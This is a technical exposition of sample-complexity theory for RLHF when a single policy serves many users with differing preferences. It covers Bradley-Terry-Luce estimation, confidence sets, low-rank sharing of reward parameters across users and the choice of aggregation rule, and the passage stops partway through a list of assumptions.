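# Sample complexity of policies trained on a single reward model aggregated from many users

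## The problem and what a guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems, especially language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it for goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as a helpful tone. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic method into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is higher when people are more likely to prefer the response. Third, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model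 they adjust is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to each prompt.

Where a program can check answers, as in mathematics or code, developers now also train models directly on the results of those checks. Lambert describes the part left to RLHF as largely style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Two people can disagree about these without either being wrong, as when one wants a three-line answer and the other wants to see every step.

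The usual method pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward model, as if all users had the same preferences. This still combines their differing preferences in some way. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a policy trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors optimises "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences".

An alternative is to record who made each comparison, estimate a separate reward function for each user, combine the estimates by an explicit rule, and train one policy on the result. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* that fine-tuning a separate model for each user may be impractical, and a regulator might insist on a single model. Using one policy for everybody raises the questions of which rule should combine the rewards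 and how many comparisons it takes to find a policy that does well under that rule.

### Three responses and two kinds of user

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of why the rule matters. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. Half the users rank them in that order from best to worst, and the other half rank them in reverse.

| Response | Reward, first half | Reward, second half | Average | Lowest |
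|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The three responses tie on average, so a policy that maximises average reward may return any of them. If it returns A or C, half the users get no reward. A rule that scores each response by the lowest reward it gives any user ranks B first. If the comparisons are pooled without user identities, the two halves' preferences cancel and every pair of responses ties, so the pooled data don't show that B is a compromise.

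The two rules can conflict without the exact tie in this example. If B's reward were 0.4 for everybody, the average would favour A and C (0.5 against 0.4), while the lowest-reward rule would still favour B (0.4 against 0). More data cannot settle which rule is right, so somebody has to choose between them.

### The setting

The theory treats each exchange as a single step, in which the policy π receives a prompt s drawn at random from a fixed distribution ρ and returns a whole response a. Statisticians call this a contextual bandit. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) starts with this setting because the annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, ranked responses based only on the current prompt.

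There are N users, and user i has a reward function r_i that stays the same across prompts. The dataset contains n comparisons per user, each consisting of a prompt, two responses a and b, the user's choice between them and the user's identity. A user can be a stakeholder group with several annotators answering on its behalf, as in Zhong and colleagues, who use the term "party". They assume that the list of parties and the weight each one deserves are decided in advance.

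The data are offline, meaning they are all collected before learning begins. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with online RLHF, where developers gather further comparisons adaptively. Developers usually work offline because human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, but they then cannot ask about a response missing from the dataset. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observe that data rarely cover every possibility, so they require coverage only of what one good policy would do.

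To get from choices to rewards one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model:

P(user i prefers a to b, given s) = σ(r_i(s, a) − r_i(s, b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When two options have equal rewards, a user is equally likely to pick either one, and the choice becomes more predictable as the gap between the rewards grows. In the example, a user from the first half picks A over C about 73% of the time and A over B about 62% of the time. Even if this user's tastes never change, they will pick C over A more than a quarter of the time. The number of comparisons matters because individual answers are noisy in this way.

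The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so, as Lambert notes, adding a constant to all of a user's rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged. That constant is the user's zero point, and it cannot be determined from comparisons, however many there are. In the three-response example, adding 1 to every reward for the second half of users makes A, B and C worth 1, 3/2 and 2 to them. Their comparisons don't change, but the lowest reward is now 1 for A, 1/2 for B and 0 for C, so the rule that previously chose the compromise, B, now selects A. Any rule that compares how well off different users are needs a convention for setting zero points, and that convention has to come from outside the data.

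The last ingredient is a form for the reward itself. The simplest is linear:

r_i(s, a) = ⟨θ_i, φ(s, a)⟩

Here φ(s, a) is the feature vector, a list of d numbers that represents response a to prompt s, and the brackets mean that we multiply each feature by its weight and add the results. All users share the same features, but each user i has their own weights θ_i, called the reward parameters. Suppose d = 2, with one feature for brevity and one for detail, and let A, B and C have the features (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1). A user with weights (1, 0) then has the rewards of the first half, and a user with weights (0, 1) has those of the second. In practice the features are the outputs of a pretrained model with its last layer removed, and they rarely have such clear meanings.

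Linearity reduces the estimation of a whole reward function to the estimation of d numbers, at some cost in realism. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that in InstructGPT the features can go on changing while the reward model trains; they hold φ fixed to simplify the analysis. Both papers on many users add a further assumption, that every user's reward depends on the same k-dimensional summary of the features, with k much smaller than d, so that one user's comparisons help to estimate another's rewards. (Zhong and colleagues write M for N and r for k. Park and colleagues write N_p for n.)

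### Suboptimality and sample complexity

The value of a policy to user i is the reward that the user can expect from it:

V_i(π) = E[r_i(s, a)], where s comes from ρ and a from π

For all users together one needs an aggregation rule, Agg, which turns N numbers into one. Applied to the users' rewards for a single response, it gives the aggregated reward of that response, and the aggregate value of a policy is the average of this over prompts and responses:

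J(π) = E[Agg(r_1(s, a), …, r_N(s, a))]

Park and colleagues define their objective in this way. Zhong and colleagues reverse the order, first averaging each user's reward and then applying the rule to V_1(π), …, V_N(π). The order makes no difference with a plain mean, but it does with the lowest-reward rule. A policy that answers A half the time and C half the time gives each user an average reward of 1/2, so under aggregation of values it does as well as one that always answers B. Under the aggregated reward it scores 0, because A and C each give half the users a reward of 0.

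Suboptimality is the aggregate value that the learned policy π̂ gives up, compared with the best policy π*:

SubOpt(π̂) = J(π*) − J(π̂)

Both terms use the users' true rewards, which nobody observes, so outside a simulation one can bound suboptimality by proof but cannot measure it directly. Suboptimality is in units of reward, which the BTL model relates to choice probabilities. When two responses differ by 0.1 in a user's reward, the user picks the better one about 52.5% of the time, which is close to a coin flip. A loss of 0.1 for that user is therefore slight if it is spread evenly over all prompts. But a gap of 1 on a tenth of the prompts gives the same average loss, and suboptimality does not distinguish the two cases.

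Sample complexity turns this into a number of comparisons. Choose a tolerable loss ε and a tolerable chance of failure δ. The sample complexity is a number n(ε, δ) such that

P(SubOpt(π̂) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ whenever n ≥ n(ε, δ)

The probability is over the random sampling of the data. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a dataset of the required size has at least a 95% chance of leading to a policy within 0.1 of the best. Since n counts the comparisons from each user, the total number of comparisons is N times n.

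Proofs usually start with a bound on the loss for a given n. For this problem the main bounds have the form C·√(X/n), where X grows with the number of unknown parameters and C, the coverage coefficient, is large when the comparisons provide little information about the responses a good policy would give. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for n gives n = C²X/ε². Halving the tolerable loss therefore takes four times as many comparisons, and so does doubling the coverage coefficient. The published bounds leave constant factors unspecified, so they describe how the required number of comparisons grows but do not give a labelling budget.

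A policy with low suboptimality can still be worse than a policy outside the class under study. For their reward-based results, Zhong and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, which always give the same response to the same prompt. Suppose we apply the lowest-value rule to the users' averages in the version of the example where B is worth 0.4 to everybody. The best deterministic policy answers B and scores 0.4, so its suboptimality within that class is zero. A policy outside the class that flips a coin between A and C would score higher, because it would give every user 0.5 on average.

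### From one reward function to many

The theory began with a single reward function. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues proved that the standard estimate of a linear reward converges to the true reward as comparisons accumulate, but that a policy maximizing this estimate can remain bad however many comparisons there are. Their remedy was pessimism, which means judging each policy by the least favourable reward function consistent with the data. The same year, Zhan and colleagues extended the analysis from linear rewards to general classes of functions, including neural networks, and to rewards that depend on a whole sequence of steps. They also allowed the benchmark to be any target policy that the data cover, so the aim became to find a policy whose value is within ε of the target's.

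Zhong and colleagues first circulated their paper on the case of many users in March 2024 and revised it substantially in 2026. Park and colleagues followed in April 2024 and describe the other paper as concurrent work. Zhong and colleagues use linear rewards and a linear summary of the features, while Park and colleagues allow more general summaries and links between reward and choice other than the BTL model. Neither paper covers every difficulty. For example, the guarantees of Zhong and colleagues assume that user identities are correct and that users do not answer strategically. A later paper, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), derives a sample complexity for training on behalf of the worst-off group, with a penalty for straying far from the starting model.

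### The procedure

The two papers of 2024 differ in detail but share an order of work:

1. Fit each user's reward parameters by maximum likelihood, that is, find the weights under which the user's recorded choices are most probable according to the BTL model.
2. Do this for all users jointly, so that everybody's comparisons help to find the shared k-dimensional summary while each user keeps their own weights on it.
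3. Around the estimates, mark out a confidence set: the reward parameters that remain plausible given the comparisons, at a stated probability of error.
4. Choose the aggregation rule. This step needs no data, and one can take it before collecting any.
5. For each candidate policy, work out the aggregate value under the least favourable rewards in the confidence set, and keep the policy for which that value is highest.
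6. Bound the suboptimality of this policy in terms of N, n, d, k and the coverage coefficient, and solve for n.

Sample complexity measures the number of comparisons needed, not computing time. The fifth step can take a great deal of computing time because it nests one optimisation inside another, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their single-user version of it is computationally hard in general. For practical use, they suggest replacing the hard limits of the confidence set with a penalty term.

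## Estimating one user's reward parameters

The first step of the procedure uses one user's recorded choices to estimate the weights of that user's reward function and to bound how far the estimates can be from the true weights. Since this step involves only one user, we drop the index i for now.

### Fitting the weights

In the BTL model a choice depends only on the difference between the two responses' features. For comparison j, let z_j = φ(s_j, a_j) − φ(s_j, b_j), and let y_j be 1 if the user picked a_j and 0 if the user picked b_j. Under weights θ, the user picks a_j with probability p_j(θ) = σ(⟨θ, z_j⟩).

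To find the maximum-likelihood weights, one minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choices, averaged over the comparisons:

ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) ∑_j [ y_j log p_j(θ) + (1 − y_j) log(1 − p_j(θ)) ]

A choice to which the weights give probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a choice to which they give probability 0.1 adds 2.3. The gradient, which collects the slopes of ℓ in each weight, is

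∇ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) ∑_j (y_j − p_j(θ)) z_j

Each comparison contributes the gap between what the user did and what the weights predicted, multiplied by the feature difference. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is

∇²ℓ(θ) = (1/n) ∑_j p_j(θ)(1 − p_j(θ)) z_j z_jᵀ

Along any direction v, the second derivative is therefore the average of p_j(1 − p_j)⟨v, z_j⟩², which is never negative. This makes ℓ convex: it has no false minima, and a standard solver will find the lowest point. (The main text of Zhu and colleagues has a sum where ℓ has an average, but the derivatives in their proof include the factor 1/n.)

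Take a user from the first half of the three-response example, whose true weights are 1 for brevity and 0 for detail. Add a fourth response, D, which is neither brief nor detailed and has the features (0, 0). Over many prompts the user compares A with D 160 times and picks A 117 times. The user also compares C with D 40 times and picks C 22 times. The feature differences are (1, 0) for the first pair and (0, 1) for the second, so each set of answers involves only one weight. The gradient is zero when

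σ(θ₁) = 117/160 and σ(θ₂) = 22/40

The solution is θ̂₁ = log(117/43) = 1.00 and θ̂₂ = log(22/18) = 0.20. The true weight on detail is zero, but the estimate is 0.20 because the user picked C two more times than an even split would give.

The fit also predicts choices between items that the user never saw together. For A against C, it predicts a reward gap of 0.80, which corresponds to a 69% chance that the user picks A. The true figure is 73%. The original Bradley-Terry method estimates a separate number for each item, so it could not predict choices involving a new item. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls the version with features Bradley-Terry regression and argues that it better describes modern reward models.

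If the user had picked A all 160 times, a larger θ₁ would always fit the data better, so no finite weight would be best. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only weight vectors of length at most B. Some such limit is necessary. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows that in the item-by-item case, the worst-case error grows without bound if rewards can be arbitrarily large.

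### The error bound

Let θ* be the true weights and θ̂ the fitted ones. When the comparisons determine all the weights, the result of Zhu and colleagues is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

Here C is an unspecified constant and γ measures how sharply the loss curves. The matrix Σ = (1/n) ∑_j z_j z_jᵀ is the covariance of the feature differences, and it defines the norm in which the bound measures error:

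‖v‖²_Σ = vᵀΣv = (1/n) ∑_j ⟨v, z_j⟩²

With v = θ̂ − θ*, this is the mean squared error in the predicted reward gaps, taken over the pairs that the user compared. An error of 0.1 in this norm means that the predicted gaps on those pairs are typically off by 0.1. The weights may be much further off in a direction that few comparisons tested. Bounding the ordinary distance between θ̂ and θ* requires dividing the error in this norm by the square root of Σ's smallest eigenvalue, which is close to zero if the comparisons cover some direction poorly.

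The proof compares the slope of the loss at the true weights, caused by noise in the answers, with the curvature of the loss. It follows Zhu and colleagues' argument but uses slopes of the loss instead of its values, which makes the constants easier to track.

**Curvature.** Suppose that no compared pair can differ in reward by more than x. Then p_j(1 − p_j) is at least

γ = 1 / (2 + e^x + e^(−x))

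for every comparison and every permitted θ. It follows from the Hessian that the second derivative along any direction v is at least γ‖v‖²_Σ.

**Distance.** Write Δ = θ̂ − θ*. At θ̂ the slope of the loss is zero. Between θ* and θ̂, the slope in the direction Δ rises by at least γ‖Δ‖²_Σ, so it must have started at least that far below zero:

γ‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ −⟨∇ℓ(θ*), Δ⟩ ≤ ‖∇ℓ(θ*)‖_Σ⁻¹ · ‖Δ‖_Σ

The second inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, with the gradient measured in the norm of the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹. Dividing by γ‖Δ‖_Σ leaves ‖Δ‖_Σ ≤ ‖∇ℓ(θ*)‖_Σ⁻¹ / γ. (If the limit B stops the fit before the slope reaches zero, the first inequality still holds.)

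**Noise.** At the true weights, y_j − p_j has mean zero, so the gradient there consists entirely of noise. A yes-or-no answer has variance at most 1/4, and the squared norm of the gradient therefore averages at most d/(4n). To limit the chance of an unusually large value, Zhu and colleagues use an inequality from Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *A tail inequality for quadratic forms of subgaussian random vectors*. With t = log(1/δ), it gives

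‖∇ℓ(θ*)‖²_Σ⁻¹ ≤ (d + 2√(dt) + 2t) / (4n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Taking the square root and dividing by γ produces the bound with explicit constants:

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ (1/(2γ)) · √((d + 2√(dt) + 2t) / n)

The error depends on the number of features d because noise can disturb every weight. More careful estimation would not remove this dependence. For the item-by-item model, Shah and colleagues prove that no method can bring the worst-case squared error below the order of d/n. The bound holds for any list of pairs, as long as later pairs do not depend on earlier answers.

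This result relies on the reward being linear in its parameters. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues obtain a bound with an extra term that does not shrink as n grows, and they leave open how to remove it.

### Why near-certain answers carry little information

Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the information one answer provides about the reward gap between two responses as p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the user picks the better response. It is highest, at 1/4, when the user is equally likely to pick either response. A user picks the better response 99.75% of the time when the reward gap is 6 and 99.97% of the time when it is 8, so telling these two cases apart takes a thousand or more answers.

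The constant γ is the lowest value that p(1 − p) can take, given the largest possible reward difference x. Zhu and colleagues allow features of length up to L and weights of length up to B, so x can be as large as 2LB. (Their lemma prints LB in the formula for γ, but the proof uses 2LB.) The number of comparisons that the bound requires for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/γ²:

| Largest reward difference x | Chance of picking the better response | γ | Comparisons required, relative to x = 0 |
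|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 200 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 10,000 |

The last column overstates the difficulty because the proof combines the worst cases for noise and curvature, which no single comparison can have together. If every compared pair differed by 6, the answers would be highly predictable, with a variance of 0.0025 instead of the 1/4 that the proof allows for. In large samples, the covariance of the fitted weights approaches the inverse of the Fisher information, divided by n. By that measure, pairs with a gap of 6 still require about 100 times as many comparisons as near-ties.

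The problem is common in theoretical work on language models. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that one response often clearly beats another in practice, and that the existing guarantees it examines become useless once rewards are even moderately large. It proposes an algorithm that chooses new comparisons as it learns. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) also relies on being able to choose comparisons. When its algorithm selects two nearly equal options, the factor 1/(p(1 − p)) stays close to 4. Neither approach helps with a dataset that has already been collected.

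Developers can still plan which comparisons to use before they ask users anything. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) scores possible sets of comparisons by the determinant of the Fisher information, computed on a reward model's last-layer features. The most useful pairs are close in reward but far apart in features. Two almost identical responses are also close in reward, but their feature difference is near zero, so a user's choice between them provides almost no information about θ.

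### What comparisons cannot reveal

Suppose some direction v satisfies ⟨v, z_j⟩ = 0 for every comparison. Adding any multiple of v to θ then leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so the loss is flat along v. The matrix Σ is singular and ‖·‖_Σ is only a semi-norm, which is zero for any error along v, however large. The bound can therefore be tiny even though the comparisons give no information about the weight along v.

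This happens if the user in the example compares only A with C. Every feature difference is then (1, −1), so the data determine only θ₁ − θ₂. The weights (1, 0), (0, −1) and (2, 1) fit equally well, however many times the user compares A with C. If A, B and C are the only responses, the choice among these weights affects only the zero point of the reward, because each response's two features add up to 1 and raising both weights by the same amount raises all three rewards by that amount. If D is also available, the choice affects the user's predicted preferences. Under (1, 0) the user likes D as much as C, under (0, −1) as much as A, and under (2, 1) less than either.

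Shah and colleagues state the corresponding condition for separate items using a graph, in which each item is a point and a line joins any two items the user has compared. If the graph is disconnected, the data cannot show how items in one piece rank against items in another.

Both responses in a comparison normally answer the same prompt, so any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt also cancels out. For example, a user may benefit far more from answers to medical questions than from answers to trivia, but comparisons within a prompt won't show this. Zhu and colleagues note that their results extend to comparisons between responses to different prompts, which could reveal such differences, although a constant added to every reward would still cancel.

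#### Where a linear reward puts zero

A linear reward with no intercept gives a reward of 0 to any response whose features are all zero. If Σ is invertible, the best-fitting weights are unique and determine the level of every reward as well as the differences between rewards. In the four-response example, D has a reward of 0 for every user, which fixes the zero point.

The choice of features fixes the zero point of each user's rewards. If we subtract the same vector v from every response's features, the feature differences and the fit stay the same, but every reward for a user with weights θ falls by ⟨θ, v⟩. This amount varies between users. With v = (1, 0), rewards fall by 1 for a user with weights (1, 0) and stay the same for a user with weights (0, 1). The comparisons give no reason to prefer one origin for the features over another, although the choice can matter when a rule compares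 users' rewards.

The papers therefore adopt conventions for handling the zero point of the rewards. Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero, which removes the ambiguity when each item has its own weight. Zhong and colleagues add the same constant, C₀, to every user's rewards and make it large enough to keep all values positive. They acknowledge that a different C₀ may lead to a different best policy. When Park and colleagues train a separate policy for each user, they subtract the user's expected reward over a reference set of responses, so the zero point has no effect.

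The BTL model, as used here, also assumes a fixed amount of noise in people's choices and measures rewards relative to it. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* multiplies the reward gap by an attention factor β, so that an inattentive user's choices are closer to coin flips. When two options are nearly tied, halving β cuts the information a choice gives about the reward parameters θ to a quarter. If β is unknown but constant, the choices determine only the product of β and θ, so a careless user with strong preferences looks the same as a careful user with weak ones.

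Numeric scores, unlike comparisons, would indicate the absolute level of a user's reward, though two users may mean different things by 7 out of 10. Shah and colleagues find that errors from scores and from comparisons shrink at the same rate and differ only by constant factors.

#### What ridge regularisation does

Ridge regularisation usually adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, which makes the minimum unique even if Σ is singular. In a direction that no comparison tested, the penalty alone determines the weight and sets it to zero. For the user who compared only A with C, the fit would be slightly smaller in magnitude than (0.5, −0.5). The penalty therefore places D halfway between A and C, whereas the user's true weights, (1, 0), place D level with C.

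Zhu and colleagues use λ differently. They leave the fit unchanged and add λ to the norm, replacing Σ with Σ + λI, where I is the identity matrix:

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²)

The new term reflects the limit on the length of the weights, since two vectors of length at most B are at most 2B apart. The suggested value of λ is (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n). With this value, the error bound in an untested direction is a fixed multiple of B for every n, so it adds nothing to the limit already assumed. The change does make the matrix invertible, which the later steps need. If Σ is already invertible, λ can be set to 0.

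### Building the confidence set

The confidence set contains every weight vector that is short enough and close enough to the fit:

{ θ : ‖θ‖ ≤ B and ‖θ − θ̂‖_Σ ≤ R }

We can set the radius R to the right-hand side of the explicit bound. The true weights satisfy that bound with probability at least 1 − δ, so they lie in the set with at least that probability. The second condition describes an ellipsoid around θ̂ that is narrow in directions the comparisons tested heavily and wide in the others.

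In the example with 200 comparisons, four fifths have the feature difference (1, 0) and one fifth have (0, 1), so Σ is diagonal with entries 0.8 and 0.2. Assume B = 2. Each feature difference has length 1, so no compared pair can differ in reward by more than 2, and γ = 0.105. For 95% confidence t = log 20 ≈ 3.00, and the radius is

R = (1/0.21) · √((2 + 4.90 + 5.99)/200) ≈ 1.21

The ellipse is therefore

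0.8(θ₁ − 1.00)² + 0.2(θ₂ − 0.20)² ≤ 1.46

The guarantee allows any weight on brevity between −0.35 and 2, and almost any weight on detail within the limit B. Because the range for brevity includes negative values, the guarantee doesn't establish that the user likes brevity, even after 200 comparisons on two features.

The large-sample approximation gives a much smaller set. At the fitted weights, p(1 − p) is about 0.20 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second, and the 95% ellipse runs from 0.56 to 1.44 for brevity and from −0.58 to 0.98 for detail. The guaranteed set would need roughly ten to twelve times as many comparisons to be as narrow, mostly because it applies the worst-case value of p(1 − p), 0.105, to every comparison. The smaller ellipse is the better guide to what these data show, but its 95% coverage is only approximate for a finite sample, and the proofs about policies require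 a statement that holds at every n.

With many users, all the confidence sets must contain their users' true parameters at once. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) fit each user separately and replace log(1/δ) with log(N/δ), which divides the permitted chance of error among the N users. For 100 users with two features each, this increases every radius by about 40%.

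Park and colleagues define the set by the reward functions' predictions instead of their weights. The set contains every candidate reward function whose predicted reward differences on the user's compared pairs are close enough, in mean square, to those of the fitted function. For linear rewards with fixed features, the set is again an ellipsoid, and the definition also applies to more general representations.

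A real model has far more than two features. With d = 4,096, the width of the last layer in some mid-sized language models, and the same γ and δ, the explicit bound requires about 9.8 million comparisons from a single user to reduce the typical error in a predicted gap to 0.1. No user will answer that many questions, so Park and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues fit all users' weights jointly.

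## Sharing data across users

Joint estimation reduces the number of unknown weights by assuming that people's tastes differ in only a few ways. Zhong et al. and Park et al. take the idea from multi-task learning, where related problems share part of their solution, so data on one helps solve the others.

### The low-rank model

Zhong and colleagues write each user's reward parameters as

θ_i = Uα_i

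The matrix U has d rows and k columns and is the same for everybody. Its columns are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. The vector α_i contains k numbers that belong to user i alone. Leaving out the constant C₀ that all users share, the reward becomes

r_i(s, a) = ⟨α_i, Uᵀφ(s, a)⟩

Here Uᵀ compresses the d features into k numbers, and α_i contains user i's weights on those numbers. The name "low-rank" refers to the d × N matrix of all users' weights, which has rank at most k. The number of unknowns falls from Nd to dk + Nk. For 1,000 users with d = 4,096 and k = 10, it falls from about 4.1 million to about 51,000.

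Suppose three features measure brevity, plain words and cited sources, and U has the columns (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A user's summary then has one number for ease of reading and one for sourcing. When a user keeps picking the shorter answer, the fit also raises that user's weight on plain words, because the two tastes go together in other users' comparisons. But the model cannot represent a user who likes short answers full of jargon, since no combination of the two columns gives the weights (0.71, −0.71, 0).

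To fit the model, one minimises the loss of the previous section over all users at once. With z_ij for the feature difference in user i's comparison j and y_ij for the answer, the joint loss is

ℓ(U, α) = −(1/(Nn)) ∑_i ∑_j [ y_ij log σ(⟨Uα_i, z_ij⟩) + (1 − y_ij) log σ(−⟨Uα_i, z_ij⟩) ]

Each user's answers affect their own α_i directly and everyone else's weights through U. Unlike the single-user loss, this loss is not convex, because it depends on the product of U and α_i, which are both unknown. The guarantee below is for the global minimum, but a solver may stop at a worse point. The minimum determines U only up to a rotation, because rotating U and rotating every α_i back leaves every θ_i unchanged. The rewards are also unchanged, since they depend on U and α_i only through θ_i.

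### The error bound and its proof

Provided that n is well above d + log(N/δ), the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all users at once,

‖θ̂_i − θ*_i‖²_Σᵢ ≲ (k² + dk² log d / N + log(N/δ)) / n

The symbol ≲ hides a constant factor. The corresponding bound for a separate fit has d + log(1/δ) in the numerator. In the new bound, d appears only in the second term, which comes from estimating U and is divided by N, the number of users. The first term does not shrink as more users take part, and the third is needed for the bound to hold for all users simultaneously.

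The proof begins with the feature differences. When n is much larger than d, each user's covariance matrix Σ_i is within about 10% of the population covariance, so errors that are small on one user's pairs are also small on every other user's.

It then repeats the single-user argument for all users together. The true and fitted weight matrices each have rank at most k. Their difference therefore has rank at most 2k, which means that all the users' errors lie in one 2k-dimensional subspace. If that subspace were fixed in advance, noise could disturb only 2k directions per user, for a total of order Nk. However, the fit picks the subspace after seeing the answers. To allow for this, the proof lays a fine grid over all possible subspaces and makes the bound hold at every grid point, which adds a term of order kd log d. The result is

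∑_i ‖θ̂_i − θ*_i‖²_Σᵢ ≲ (Nk + kd log d + log(1/δ)) / n

Dividing the total squared error by N gives an average of order (k + kd log d / N)/n per user. This is smaller than the theorem's bound by a factor of k, but one user could account for most of the total.

To give a guarantee for each individual user, the proof uses the Davis-Kahan theorem to show that the fitted subspace is close to the true one. The theorem limits the angle between two subspaces when the matrices they come from are close and the true matrix has no very small singular values. If N users spread evenly over k directions, each direction receives only 1/k of the total signal, which leads to the additional factor of k. Zhong and colleagues connect this factor with an open problem in classical estimation.

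Once Û is close to U, only the k numbers in α_i remain to be fitted for each user. The error of that regression is of order (k + log(N/δ))/n, plus a term due to the error in Û. Adding the two gives the theorem.

### When users are too alike

The Davis-Kahan step depends on the diversity condition that ν is positive and κ stays below a constant, where ν is the smallest eigenvalue of the k × k matrix (1/N) ∑_i α_iα_iᵀ and κ is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. This requires at least k users who together cover every direction of the summary reasonably evenly, though any two of them may still agree.

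Suppose k = 2 and the summary consists of brevity and detail. If half the users have α = (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), both eigenvalues are 1/2 and κ = 1. If everyone has (1, 0), the eigenvalues are 1 and 0. The comparisons then contain no information about the second column of U, so its fitted values are noise. This case is easy to fix by setting k = 1.

A small minority is harder to handle. If 1% of users have (0, 1), the eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.01. In the proof, the error in the subspace is the total error multiplied by κ/(νN), and κ/ν is now 9,900, compared with 2 for an even split. Adding users in the same proportions reduces the error only slowly. Recruiting more minority users until they make up 10% of the panel lowers κ/ν to 90.

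The bound on the error averaged across users doesn't require diversity, so most users' estimates stay good even when a few tastes dominate the panel. Users with rare tastes may still have large errors, which barely raise the average because these users are few. This matters a great deal if the aggregation rule uses the lowest reward, because these users may well be the worst off.

### How many users make sharing worthwhile

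Ignoring constants and the terms in δ, the bound for sharing is smaller than the bound for separate fits when

k² + dk² log d / N < d, that is, N > k² log d / (1 − k²/d)

With d = 4,096 and k = 10, the break-even point is about 850 users. It rises to about 3,700 users for k = 20 and 53,000 for k = 50. From k = 64 onwards, k² is at least d, and no number of users is enough to break even. The table gives the leading term of the numerator for k = 10. Its last column uses the bound on the average user, for which the break-even point is about 83 users.

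| Users N | Separate fits | Sharing, every user | Sharing, average user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,096 | 34,170 | 3,417 |
| 1,000 | 4,096 | 3,507 | 351 |
| 10,000 | 4,096 | 441 | 44 |
| 100,000 | 4,096 | 134 | 13 |

An earlier step in the same proof, which does not use the shared structure, bounds the joint fit's average squared error by order d/n, the same order as for separate fits. The entry of 34,170 therefore does not mean that 100 users are better off with separate fits, only that the theorem does not establish a benefit for each individual when there are few users.

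The more serious restriction is that n must be well above d, so every user must answer well over 4,096 questions before the theorem applies to them. With fewer than d comparisons, a user's Σ_i is singular and the first step of the proof fails. The theorem therefore improves estimates only for users who have already answered enough questions for a separate fit, and not for those with only a handful of comparisons, who need the most help.

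Each user should need fewer comparisons, because only k weights are specific to that user. If U were known exactly, the explicit single-user bound with 10 weights would require about 61,000 comparisons for a typical error of 0.1, under the same assumptions that gave 9.8 million for 4,096 weights. The large-sample approximation gives about 5,000, if p(1 − p) is around 0.2 for each comparison. Both figures assume perfect sharing across users, and they are still high for one person.

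The theorem's constants also matter. The theorem assumes that feature differences vary by similar amounts in all d directions and that no feature vector is longer than L. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix add up to at most (2L)², so if they are equal, each is at most 4L²/d. A user whose weights have length at most B then has a typical reward gap of at most 2LB/√d. For d = 4,096, a typical gap of 1 requires 2LB to be at least 64. But 2LB is also the largest gap the proof allows for, and at 64 the curvature constant γ is below 10⁻²⁷. Real gaps would rarely be that large, so this is a weakness of the worst-case analysis and not a reason to avoid joint estimation. Still, the figure of 850 users illustrates how the requirement scales and is not a forecast.

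### Summaries that need not be linear

Park and colleagues replace Uᵀφ with ψ(φ(s, a)), where ψ is any function from a chosen family, such as neural networks, that turns d features into k numbers. Their Algorithm 1 searches for the ψ and the user weights α_i that together make all the recorded choices most probable.

A neural network has no simple dimension to put into a bound, so the bound uses the bracketing number 𝒩 to measure the size of the family of reward functions. A bracket is a pair of functions, one above the other and nowhere more than a small distance apart. It covers a set of reward functions if the choice probabilities they imply lie between the two. The bracketing number is the smallest number of brackets that covers the whole family, and its logarithm serves as a parameter count. For linear summaries, log 𝒩 is of order dk + Nk, up to a logarithmic factor, compared with Nd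 for separate fits.

The guarantee relies on four assumptions:

1. The family contains the true summary, and each user's reward is a weighted sum of its k outputs.
2. The users' weights are diverse, in essentially the sense above.
3. If two summaries can produce nearly the same rewards on average for a diverse set of users, then after a rotation they nearly agree on every response.
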